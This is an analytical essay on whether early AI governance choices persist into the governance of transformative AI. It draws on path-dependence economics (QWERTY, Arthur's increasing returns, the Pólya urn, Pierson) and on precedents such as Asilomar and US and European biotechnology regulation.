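# Do Early AI Governance Choices Shape How Transformative AI Is Governed?

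## What was claimed between 2018 and 2020, and by whom

AI governance consists of the norms, policies, laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Little of it existed in 2018. Companies and public bodies had begun to issue codes of ethics, and the European Commission had convened an expert group. Most of the systems under discussion did one narrow job, such as reading medical scans or steering a car. In 2026 much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

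Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers argued that the rules, habits and organisations then forming around modest AI systems would still influence how far more powerful ones were governed. This would mean that a person drafting a rule on biased hiring software in 2018 was also doing early work on the governance of transformative AI, perhaps without meaning to. If the researchers were wrong, the two jobs are separate and progress on one does little to advance the other.

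The term "transformative AI" has been used loosely. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, used it for advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. This definition requires more than the reorganisation of an industry but less than a change on the scale of the agricultural revolution.

### A quarrel over where to look

The argument grew out of a disagreement over whether to focus on near-term or long-term concerns about AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI experts into "presentists", who wanted attention on existing and near-term systems, and "futurists", who wanted it on the radically different systems that might come later. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had written in 2016 that warnings of an existential threat were a distraction from the discrimination that algorithms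 were already causing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The futurists' ethical argument was that if future lives count as much as present ones, and there may be vastly more of them, then even a small chance that AI changes the course of civilisation outweighs most of the current agenda.

Some people tried to ease the dispute by denying that the two kinds of work competed. Viktoriya Krakovna, writing for the Future of Life Institute (2018), saw little trade-off in funding, which was growing for both, or in talent, since the two fields tended to attract different people. Media attention was scarcer, but Krakovna thought nearly all of it could in theory go to current concerns.

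A person could accept this truce and still think that a 2018 rule on hiring software would be irrelevant by the time transformative AI arrived. We are concerned here with the bolder claim that work on present systems changes what happens later.

### What each author said

The plainest statement came in January 2019, in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of concerns a mistake. (Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.) They said people worried about the long term should look at the short term because the research directions, policies and collaborations of the day "could significantly affect long-term outcomes". They also thought people working on present harms could use the forecasting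 and contingency work of people focused on the long term.

Later writers often compress this claim, so its exact wording matters. Its subject includes research directions, policies and collaborations, which are very different things, and one might last where another disappears. "Could" makes it a claim about what is possible. "Significantly" means that a trace of influence in a footnote would not be enough. "Long-term outcomes" covers far more than governance.

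Dafoe's research agenda, which Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI released in August 2018, deals with extreme risks from advanced AI and is mostly about the future. Towards the end, Dafoe gives two reasons why studying ideal global arrangements for future AI should help firms and countries now. The first is that present and future governance problems "overlap extensively". They differ mainly in whose interests need representing, whether the arrangement may have to withstand military and economic competition, and how high the stakes are. The second is that we would like to build the principles and mechanisms we will need later into the arrangements we make today, "when the stakes are relatively low".

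Redistribution is an example of why timing might matter. If AI one day makes some firm or country enormously rich, it would be hard to get the winner to promise to share that wealth. Dafoe suggests that a collective promise may be possible in advance, and names three conditions that favour it. People discount the future, so a distant sacrifice matters little to them today. An extra billion means less to someone who already has many, so the winner would lose little by sharing. Nobody yet knows who the winner will be, so the promise is a kind of insurance for everyone who signs.

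This idea is clever, but it is also a hope. Dafoe writes that we "would ideally like" to do the embedding and that the redistribution commitment "may be possible". He describes the work on ideal governance as the least developed part of the agenda. The reasoning also has a difficulty, because people who readily make a commitment when the stakes are low may not honour it once the stakes are high, and the stakes are one of the three things Dafoe expects to change.

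Baum offers something closer to a mechanism, based on researchers' norms. Most AI researchers work on near-term systems, so it is easiest to interest them in the social effects of those systems. If caring about such effects becomes a normal part of the job, and the norm lasts until what was once long-term AI becomes their current work, they will apply it to the new systems too. No one will have needed to persuade them beforehand to take speculation about superintelligence seriously. Baum adds a slower route, in which researchers who start to reflect on ethics come to care about future generations, as many futurists did.

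Baum acknowledges that the argument depends on the norm lasting, and states it conditionally. The evidence that the norm would last is an analogy with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, together with the gradual advance of interdisciplinary research in universities. This evidence is weak because the examples are all norms that lasted, and because a moral conviction that whole societies came to share over generations is a poor guide to a professional habit in a young, fast-growing and well-paid field.

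Baum's remarks on policy are easier to believe. Near-term issues had already led legal scholars to learn some of the technical details of AI, and regulation would create government jobs for people who understand the technology, though Baum concedes that high private salaries would make them hard to recruit. Their expertise would remain useful as new models came out. Institutions set up for AI governance could also outlast the systems that prompted them. Baum follows the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses in proposing that rules use general language, with the example "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". A rule like that could survive almost any technical change because it requires very little in particular. Anyone who writes law for systems that do not exist yet faces the same tradeoff between durability and specificity.

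Peter Cihon applied the idea to technical standards in a 2019 report, and Dafoe, in a 2020 essay, applied it to how governance research has an effect. The most urgent version came slightly later, in Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021). The paper argued that the two camps should cooperate through what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on their reasons for it. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI while writing the paper.

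Stix and Maas urged haste because they saw a window of opportunity closing. AI policy was new, and people could still choose how to frame the problems and which instruments to use. They argued that the field would very probably become more rigid as framings, public perceptions and stakeholders' interests settled, and that current dynamics had the potential to "lock in a range of path-dependencies". Path dependence means, roughly, that earlier events change how likely or difficult later outcomes are. It can entrench bad policy as well as good. Stix and Maas thought other groups might move faster and establish a less benign framing, and they noted that discussion of AI had been shifting towards competition and arms races.

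They also discuss emergencies, which the earlier authors do not. When a new problem appears, officials can seldom wait for a law written for it, and existing rules are often the second-best option available, though they may fit badly. A rule can therefore persist even if nobody planned for it to or thinks it is a good rule.

Stix and Maas also address the most obvious objection, which is that AI systems or the political and regulatory setting may change so much that policy written now will be useless, so it would be better to wait. They reply that this view does not seem common or deeply held, and that current policy and research may have a longer "shelf life" than people assume. The first point does not answer the objection, since a rare view can be correct, and the second is a conjecture. To make policy more likely to last, they suggest writing policies that do not rely on further advances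 in AI and would not become obsolete if those advances occur.

### Present systems, distant effects

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" make it unclear what these writers were claiming. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people used them to draw four different distinctions. *Capabilities* is whether someone studies current systems or much more advanced ones. *Impacts* is how far into the future the effects extend. *Certainty* is whether the problems are well understood or speculative, and *extremity* is whether the effects may be especially large. All four are matters of degree, and a researcher's focus can be near-term on one and long-term on another.

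Distinguishing a system's capabilities from its impacts is useful because a technically modest system can still have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention injustices that current algorithms might make irreversible, and data-intensive applications that are changing people's expectations of privacy. They classed most of their own research as work on the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term capabilities, an area they thought others had neglected.

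The claim about early governance also concerns the effects, years later, of a choice about present systems. For the claim to hold, those effects must also reach the governance of systems far more advanced than the ones the choice was about. A privacy rule that protects medical records for thirty years has a long-term impact, but it supports the claim only if it also changes how somebody governs transformative AI.

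The other two dimensions explain why the claim appealed to both camps. The choice is concrete, which suits people who distrust speculation, and its possible benefit is very large, which suits people who care most about extreme outcomes. There is still uncertainty, but it is now about the link between the choice and its distant effect rather than about the problem.

### Four premises

Ben Garfinkel, whom Dafoe thanks in his 2018 agenda for comments and related work, gave a sceptical talk in London that year called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018). Garfinkel granted that AI would probably transform the world but denied that this alone gives anyone much leverage over the result. Electricity and the steam engine also transformed the world, yet it is hard to say what someone could have done early on that would have had lasting and foreseeably good effects. An Englishman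 in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well might not have been able to do much about it. In Garfinkel's account, people have leverage only when something could turn out more than one way and the outcome will last, with effects that are foreseeably good or bad.

Put that test together with the obsolescence objection that Stix and Maas report, and the case for early governance comes apart into four premises:

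1. **Alternatives.** People around 2018 to 2020 had real options, and a different choice was possible.
2. **Persistence.** What they chose stayed in place, or left something behind that did.
3. **Relevance.** It still bears on governance after the capabilities of AI have changed.
4. **Foresight.** Somebody at the time could have told, better than by guessing, whether its influence would be good or bad.

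None of these authors sets out the argument this way, but each relies on some of its premises. Baum's claim about durable norms concerns persistence, and Dafoe's claim that present and future problems overlap concerns relevance. The claim that the window is closing mostly concerns alternatives, since hurrying makes sense only while there are still options to choose from.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose every large AI company adopts a safety policy in one year and keeps it for the next ten. This looks like persistence, but if customers and insurers would have forced the same policy on the companies anyway, the early decision made no difference and the alternatives premise fails. It also matters what would have happened if nobody had acted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* warns against assuming that a lack of formal governance means a lack of oversight,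 based on the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a destructive program on the early internet in 1988. Where governance mechanisms are unclear, courts apply existing tort, criminal or contract law. An early AI rule should therefore be compared with the decisions courts would have improvised without it, which may have been better or worse.

Persistence can be a misleading sign of relevance. A definition may remain in law for years while regulators do all their work on frontier models under another instrument. Conversely, an organisation may drop its original task entirely and still matter, because it has staff, legal powers and a budget when a new task arises.

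The first three premises, if true, establish that early choices had an influence. The fourth, foresight, is also needed to conclude that anyone should have worked on early choices *in order to* improve the governance of transformative AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should put about 34 per cent on the first three together and 24 per cent on all four. The premises are certainly not independent, but four plausible steps can still lead to an unlikely conclusion.

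Two of the premises are in tension. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) describe a problem familiar from older work on managing technology. There is most room for choice early on, when nobody knows what a technology's effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, groups with an interest in the technology's continued expansion have formed, and controlling it has become politically difficult. Parson and colleagues call the tension real but not absolute, so there may be a period when enough is known to make an informed choice and the choice can still matter. Whether 2018 to 2020 was such a period for AI is a factual question.

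Garfinkel most doubted that early decisions would last and that people could foresee their effects. Apart from the major religions, few human decisions seem to have lasted for very long periods, and even fewer in a way that people could have predicted. Garfinkel thought that even rapid progress would probably not bring truly irreversible decisions about AI any time soon. But Garfinkel was asking about effects over centuries or more, whereas an early choice needs to last only until transformative AI arrives to shape how it is governed, which might be a decade or two. Most of Garfinkel's doubts about persistence therefore don't undermine the claim that early choices matter in this way. The doubt about foresight is harder to answer, since a decade of rapid change is enough to turn a sensible rule into an obstacle. Garfinkel still ended the talk fairly optimistic about work on AI governance,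 because no other cause offered much assurance of long-term impact either and very few people were working on this one.

### How strong a claim?

People who agree that early choices "shape" later governance may agree on very little, because the claim can be read in three ways. On the weak reading, early choices have some influence: legislators reuse a phrase in a later law, or a regulator hires someone who trained in 2019. This is almost certainly true and hardly worth debating. On the middle reading, early choices change how hard it is to pass a good rule or how soon officials can act on it. On the strong reading, early choices lead to lock-in, a state that has become very hard to leave even when people know of a better one.

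Recent authors still make this claim, often more firmly than the first ones did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drawing on the history of the internet, states that "early policy choices shape long-term outcomes" and warns that the present opportunity may not last indefinitely. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm (2025)*, which treats AI governance as a problem of complex systems, says that early interventions can lock systems into trajectories that later regulation struggles to correct. The table sorts the main claims by strength.

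| Work | What carries over | How firmly | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | Researchers' norms, policy expertise, institutions | Conditional on the norms lasting | Middle |
| Dafoe | Principles and institutional mechanisms | An aim, with no forecast that it will work | Middle |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Research directions, policies, collaborations | "Could significantly affect" | Middle |
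| Stix and Maas | Framings, policy instruments, gains already secured | Rigidity very likely, lock-in possible | Middle, leaning strong |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Design choices and security protocols | "Will shape" | Middle |
| *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* | Trajectories of whole systems | "Can lock" | Strong |

The weak reading needs only one traceable borrowing. The middle reading needs a comparison that gives some reason to think later governance would have been slower, more expensive or worse if people had chosen differently. To show lock-in, we need a case in which decision-makers know of a better arrangement and want it, but still find it too hard to switch. It isn't enough that a rule has lasted, since people may have kept it simply because they like it.

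The two readings also lead to different advice. If early choices make later ones somewhat easier or harder, it makes sense to follow Dafoe and put good principles in place while that is easy. If early choices lock in, mistakes become permanent too, so anyone who doubts their own foresight has reason to make as few irreversible choices as possible. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* takes the second approach and recommends treating policies as provisional, with ways to revise them and roll them back built in from the start.

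## How early choices persist and how they are undone

Even when a legislature writes a review date into a rule, the rule can be hard to remove, because by that date companies have hired people to comply with it, lawyers have built practices on it and other rules refer to it. Since the 1980s economists and political scientists have studied such cases under the name "path dependence". The more useful versions of the idea go beyond the claim that history matters, and explain why early choices become harder to reverse over time and when people reverse them anyway.

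### Increasing returns in markets

The best-known case is the layout of the English-language keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent years rearranging the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout, putting all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in one row so that salesmen could type the brand name quickly. QWERTY's success still looked unlikely at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines and inventors already knew how to build typewriters without typebars.

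David attributed the layout's success to touch typing, which appeared late in that decade and which teachers taught on Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and people learning to type wanted the layout that most offices had. Changing a machine's keys cost less than retraining typists, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too, although there was no mechanical reason to use it on their machines. David concluded that competition had settled the industry on the "wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's 1932 layout paid for itself within ten days.

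The economist Brian Arthur worked out the general logic of how early choices persist. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody prefers the left or the right side of the road. At first drivers choose more or less at random, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone has a reason to join it. An event as small as a dog running into the road at the wrong moment might determine which side everyone ends up driving on.

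*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the mature version of the model. People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. In the figures that Puffert adapts from it in *Path Dependence*, a newcomer gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they like and 8 from the other when neither has any users, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, everyone therefore picks it from then on, including people who would have preferred its rival.

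Neither technology in that example is better overall. Arthur also gave a case in which one of them is:

| Number of earlier adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it offers a payoff of 10 and B offers only 4. Everyone after that also chooses A, because B still has no users and its payoff stays at 4. If payoffs rise after every ten adopters, a hundred people who each take the higher payoff available to them collect a total of 1,450 from A, but they would have collected 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

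Economists say that an option has increasing returns when its use makes it more attractive to use again. The possible result is lock-in.

### The Pólya urn

A thought experiment shows why early events can matter so much. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two thirds.

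Suppose that seven of the first ten draws are red. The urn now holds 8 red balls and 4 blue ones, so red's share is 8/12, or 67 per cent. This is also the best forecast of red's share in the long run. The next draw will raise the share to 9/13 with probability 8/12, or lower it to 8/13 with probability 4/12, and the average works out as

(8/12 × 9/13) + (4/12 × 8/13) = 2/3.

The same reasoning applies to every later draw. The actual share will typically shift by about 13 percentage points up or down before it settles, but the average change is zero.

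The first draw moved red's share by 17 percentage points. The eleventh can move it by about 5, and the thousandth by at most 0.1. Ten draws that include seven reds leave the same urn in any order, but early draws matter more because they change the odds for all later draws.

If someone adds 100 blue balls after the tenth draw, the urn holds 8 red balls out of 112, and red's expected long-run share drops from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. The early draws still affect the outcome, but far less than the added balls do. A strict AI law passed after a disaster might similarly outweigh a decade of voluntary practice.

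The timing of the intervention also matters. Suppose that red still has two thirds of the urn after 1,000 draws, with 668 balls out of 1,002. Adding the same hundred blue balls then lowers red's share only to 61 per cent, because the effect depends on the size of the addition relative to what has already accumulated. For AI governance, we would also want to know whether officials made the rules of the 2020s by copying earlier ones, which is like drawing from the urn, or in response to events, which is like adding balls from outside.

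The basic urn shows a weaker effect than the keyboard story, because red can end up with any share and blue need not disappear. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues showing that in a stronger version, where increasing returns have no upper limit, one colour's share eventually approaches 100 per cent.

*What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (Reddel, 2020), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, applied models of this kind to openness in AI research. Reddel divided openness into eleven dimensions, including source code, data, safety techniques and the timing of releases, and gave each one five levels. In the model, the field moves to a new combination of levels every year, usually one close to the last. Reddel also assumed a pull towards openness, because programmers like to share, critics attacked OpenAI when it held back parts of its language model GPT-2, and nobody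 can retract a file that hundreds of people have downloaded. With this pull, the model ends at maximum openness on every dimension. Reddel thought that dangerous, and recommended keeping code, data, science and development tools closed while being as open as possible about safety techniques, organisations' goals and the membership of ethics boards.

Most of this result comes from the assumed pull. Reddel concedes that the pull may be tiny, or absent on some dimensions, and that the model reaches its end state only after unlimited time, which may be too late to matter for superintelligence. Another difficulty is conceptual. If the field becomes fully open wherever it starts, its history affects only how it gets there, and David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, classes processes that always reach the same stable end state as path-independent.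 The thesis is better read as an early attempt to state the problem precisely than as a forecast.

### Five mechanisms, and why politics may be stickier

To use the urn as a model of institutions, we have to say what corresponds to adding the extra ball. Following the economic historian Douglass North, the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that four mechanisms from Arthur's work on technology also apply to institutions. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) added a fifth mechanism, power.

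Set-up costs are the earliest reason a choice persists. A government that has built a laboratory for testing AI models can test the next model for much less than a new agency could. Pierson points out that such an investment keeps producing benefits, while any replacement would need a large new one. The original investment therefore still matters to later decisions, even though economists usually tell people to ignore money they cannot get back.

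An existing arrangement works better as people learn to use it. Inspectors who have applied a rule for five years know where it is vague and how companies get round it. An alternative that seems better designed starts without that knowledge.

Coordination can help early choices persist when people gain from doing what others do. A company that sells in thirty countries would rather fill in one safety report than thirty, so a format that several countries already use attracts more countries. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, makes a similar point about organisations, whose members need shared codes and channels of information to work together. David compares these to durable machinery. Shared experience also gives people consistent expectations of one another, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them.

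Expecting a standard to succeed can also make it succeed, even before it has brought any benefit. Businesses that expect a draft standard to win will comply early, and once they have paid to comply, they have a reason to defend the draft.

Power is different because it can entrench an arrangement without making it more useful to anyone except those who hold power. A group with authority can change the rules to get more authority, so a small early advantage grows. Pierson adds that this can become hard to see, because once one side is strong enough, its opponents stop fighting battles they expect to lose, and the absence of conflict looks like agreement. If the companies that helped write the first AI safety standard also choose who revises it, an uncontested revision would not prove that everyone is content with it.

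Pierson argues that all this is common in politics and often harder to reverse there than in markets. Customers can leave a bad shop, but a law binds even the people who dislike it. A poor agency also seldom faces a rival that takes its customers, while firms lose money if their products are poor. Politics has no equivalent of price, so it is hard to tell that a policy is failing and harder to tell which part is at fault. People then fit new information to their existing beliefs.

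Politicians have little reason to make sacrifices now for a benefit that arrives after they leave office. Pierson's example is David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". Some rules are also designed to be hard to change. Politicians who fear that their opponents will win the next election may protect a policy so well that they cannot change it themselves.

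This is mostly an argument about what we should expect, and Pierson does not measure how path dependence in politics compares with path dependence in markets. The numbers Pierson does give can be read in more than one way. The sociologist Theda Skocpol tracked American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled at least 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups limited to one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above the threshold a century or more later. That is impressive for organisations of any kind, but the other thirty were not, and the survivors may have lasted because members found them useful.

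Governments, unlike markets, can also order everyone to switch at once. Pierson calls Britain's move to metric units a modest case, because the main difficulty was getting people to move together and the costs of switching were fairly low. A common form for reporting AI incidents might be equally easy to replace, but an agency with thousands of staff and a body of case law would be harder.

### The dispute over lock-in

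The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis first challenged the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments David relied on were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent at most. An advantage that small would never repay the cost of retraining a typist.

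They were less successful in challenging David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that they never addressed the role of independent typing schools. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. Historians still disagree. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) tested several stories about the layout's origins and found strong support for David. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that David's article entrenched two misconceptions. On balance, early events quite plausibly determined which keyboard layout won, but it is doubtful that we lose much by using it.

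Liebowitz and Margolis make a broader criticism of what people mean by path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They distinguish three degrees of it and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats.

- **First degree.** The two formats are equally good and chance decides between them. The choice lasts, but nobody loses by it.
- **Second degree.** Beta turns out to be better, but nobody could have known that when they chose. People regret the result, though they made no avoidable mistake.
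- **Third degree.** People knew or could have found out that Beta was better, and had a workable way of getting it, but ended up with VHS anyway.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are everywhere. Only the third would show that markets make avoidable errors, and they think it is very rare. Arthur's table shows why. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is an unavoidable mistake. If somebody does know them, that person can buy the rights to B, subsidise the first users and recover the money later. The actual history of video recorders fits their view fairly well. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, whose larger cassette allowed longer recordings, outsold it within months of its launch. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later looked for lasting attachment to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none, according to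 Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

David replied that path dependence is a claim about how a process unfolds, whereas the critics were answering a claim about efficiency. Even when two outcomes are equally efficient, history might determine which one occurs, and therefore which company survives or who becomes rich. David and Arthur also used "lock-in" for any stable position, good or bad, that a system will not leave without an outside shock. Liebowitz and Margolis reserve the word for situations that everyone would gain by leaving, even after counting all the costs of moving. David was not surprised that such situations are rare, since sensible people would already have left them.

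The costs of moving to a different arrangement may themselves result from the early choice. An agency may be right to keep a clumsy rule because replacing it would be too expensive, but it might have avoided that expense by choosing differently at the start. David's example is the computer code that threatened to fail in the year 2000. Programmers spent heavily on patching existing software, which might have been trivial to modify if it had used a different date format. Such patching also makes lock-in hard to notice, since people keep repairing a bad arrangement before it becomes intolerable.

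Pierson's reply is the most important for governance. The market remedies depend on someone being able to own the better option and profit from it, but nobody can patent a better regulator or constitution, or raise venture capital for one. The critics Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior options in private markets but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

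Their three degrees are still useful for testing claims about AI. If a legal definition from 2019 now causes trouble that nobody could have foreseen, this is second-degree path dependence, and the lesson for 2019 is limited. If officials had a better draft and good reasons to prefer it, the case is third-degree, and somebody could have acted differently. The practical case for early work depends on the premise about foresight, and that premise depends on how many cases are third-degree.

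### Change without collapse

The urn suggests a short open period followed by a long freeze. Political scientists call the open period a critical juncture, meaning a short time when choices are unusually open and their effects unusually lasting. Pierson points out that a juncture is critical only if some mechanism keeps its results in place afterwards, however much happened during it. Small events can also have large effects if they come early enough, even if they don't seem dramatic at the time.

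Institutions keep changing after a juncture. Pierson calls this bounded change, meaning that people still have choices but earlier commitments limit which ones are practical. Larger breaks come when new conditions overwhelm whatever was holding the arrangement in place. David gives the example of American telephone regulation. Microwave transmission began to undermine it in the 1950s, and it gave way to a more liberal regime with the break-up of AT&T.

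Many changes need no such break. In work from the 2000s onwards, Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck and James Mahoney described four ways in which institutions can gradually become very different. A hypothetical 2019 rule that requires employers to test hiring software for bias once a year can serve as an example.

In *layering*, the legislature leaves that rule alone and adds new ones, perhaps for general-purpose AI models. The additions may eventually matter far more than the original, though they have to be compatible with it. *Drift* happens when the text stays the same but circumstances change. Employers might start to use AI agents that fall outside the rule's definition of hiring software, so that it covers fewer decisions every year. In *conversion*, officials use the old rule for a new purpose, for instance by reading the duty to test for bias as a duty to test for deception. In *displacement*,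 another rule replaces the old one, either at once or as people gradually stop using it.

Mahoney and Thelen tied these forms to how easily defenders of the old rule can block its removal and how much freedom officials have in interpreting or enforcing it. When the defenders are strong, layering is likely if officials have little freedom, and drift is likely if they have a lot. When the defenders are weak, reformers can displace a rule that gives officials little freedom, while conversion is likely if the rule gives them a lot. These are tendencies, and one institution can go through several of these forms.

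Because of drift and conversion, a rule's survival can be a misleading sign of its relevance. An early choice also has some influence on layering if lawmakers would have written the new rules differently without it. The number of rules from 2018 to 2020 that are still in force is therefore a poor measure of those rules' influence.

### Telling influence from resemblance

Suppose a company pledge from 2019 and a law from 2025 both require developers to test AI systems before release. The pledge may have shaped the law, or dangerous products may have led both the company and the legislature to require testing. The resemblance may also be slight, since any sensible rule would mention testing. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish these explanations.

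| Evidence to look for | If the early choice had an influence | If there was a common cause or only a resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Drafts cite the earlier text, the same people worked on both, or odd features recur that serve no present purpose | The two agree only where any competent drafter would have written the same thing |
| Places that chose differently at first | They still differ later under similar pressures | They arrive at much the same rule |
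| Loss of the original reason | The arrangement stays | People drop it, or keep it only where it is still useful |
| Cost of switching | It rises as people adapt, and decision-makers give it as a reason for rejecting alternatives | It stays low, or plays no part in the decision |
| Loss of the supporting mechanism | The arrangement weakens soon afterwards | Little changes |

Odd features shared by two laws are especially good evidence of copying. Two legislatures that face the same danger may both require safety tests, but they are unlikely to invent the same awkward exception independently. Copying alone shows only that early choices had some influence on later ones. To show path dependence in Pierson's sense, we also need evidence that leaving the path became harder. Galbraith and Kay, drawing on earlier work in political science, also require that initial conditions still matter after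 a long time and that the system has reached an equilibrium through forces within it. Eight years of AI governance may be too short to meet that standard.

Comparing places can understate the influence of an early choice, because a country that made no such choice may have copied its neighbour's rule. When a choice outlasts its original reason, that is also ambiguous evidence of lock-in. QWERTY outlived the jamming typebars, but if the critics are right that it is not much slower than the alternatives, people had no strong reason to replace it.

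Pierson admits that such claims are hard to test because they involve many variables and few cases. AI governance has only a handful of large jurisdictions and frontier developers, and they watch one another closely. Pierson suggests studying the stages between the early choice and the later outcome. If a definition written in 2019 appears in a statute five years later, a researcher would read the successive drafts, find out who proposed an alternative, and check whether it lost on its merits or because too many people had already built on the old wording.

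## What the governance of earlier technologies shows

It is too early to know whether an AI rule from 2019 will still matter in 2040, but rules on genetic engineering go back fifty years and attempts to control nuclear weapons go back eighty. AI governance writers have drawn on both. In several of these cases, one part of an early choice lasted for decades while another disappeared within a few years, so it helps to look at the parts separately.

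### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried about what might escape from a laboratory, such as a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus. They paused part of the work, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume it. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated danger, and that some should wait. Only four or five people voted against the closing statement, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The next day an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson became director of NIH later that year, so his account is partly an insider's.

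NIH loosened the strictest rules first. One working group at Asilomar had put all experiments with random fragments of DNA from complex organisms in the highest hazard class, which few laboratories had the facilities to handle. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and at the end of 1978 NIH relaxed the rules. Fredrickson argues against judging Asilomar by the fact that the feared hazards never appeared, because the participants could not have known they wouldn't.

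Other parts lasted much longer. NIH defined recombinant DNA in 1976, and in early 1990 its committee was still only discussing whether to revise the definition. When new techniques arrived, officials mostly added to the guidelines, which is the layering described in the last section. For example, NIH (2024) added requirements for research on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. In slides from June 2026, NIH (2026) called the guidelines the foundation of biosafety practice for 50 years and noted that other federal agencies had adopted them.

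In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines and took comments until 19 October, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. NIH's table of the main changes (NIH, 2026) shows that some of the 1970s choices would remain. The rules would still be a condition of NIH funding, and committees at each institution would still review experiments. But the trigger for review would change from genetic modification to a known or potential biohazard, so natural disease agents would be covered and genetically modified plants no longer would be. Under the old trigger, work on a natural virus that makes people ill could fall outside the guidelines because nobody had altered its genes.

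Stix and Maas use Asilomar for a different purpose, as an example of a scientific community that cooperated, set shared standards and so encouraged an informed public debate. Their claim is about how experts gain influence, and it would hold even if NIH had scrapped the rules in 1980. At the conference, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, warned of his fear that the recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Congress debated bills, but the guidelines never became a statute, which probably made them easier to relax once the evidence changed.

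### Biotechnology law in the United States and Europe

When genetically engineered products approached the market in the 1980s, the United States and the European Community made opposite choices. In 1986 the US government decided to regulate them under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture would deal with risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency with pesticides and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with food. This policy rested on the assumption that genetic engineering as a process posed no special risks, as the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* explains. In 1990 the Community passed two directives specifically on genetically modified organisms, under which the need for authorisation depended on how an organism had been made.

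The American choice had the odd result that some gene-edited crops fell outside the Department of Agriculture's rules. The department had authority over plant pests, so its rules covered an engineered plant if it contained genetic material from a pest, or if officials had reason to think the plant itself might be a pest. The rules covered many early products because engineers often used a plant-infecting bacterium to carry new genes into a crop. Gene editing with CRISPR, a tool from 2012 that can change DNA at a chosen point, often leaves no pest material in the plant. In 2016 the department told a researcher at Penn State that its rules did not cover a mushroom edited to brown more slowly.

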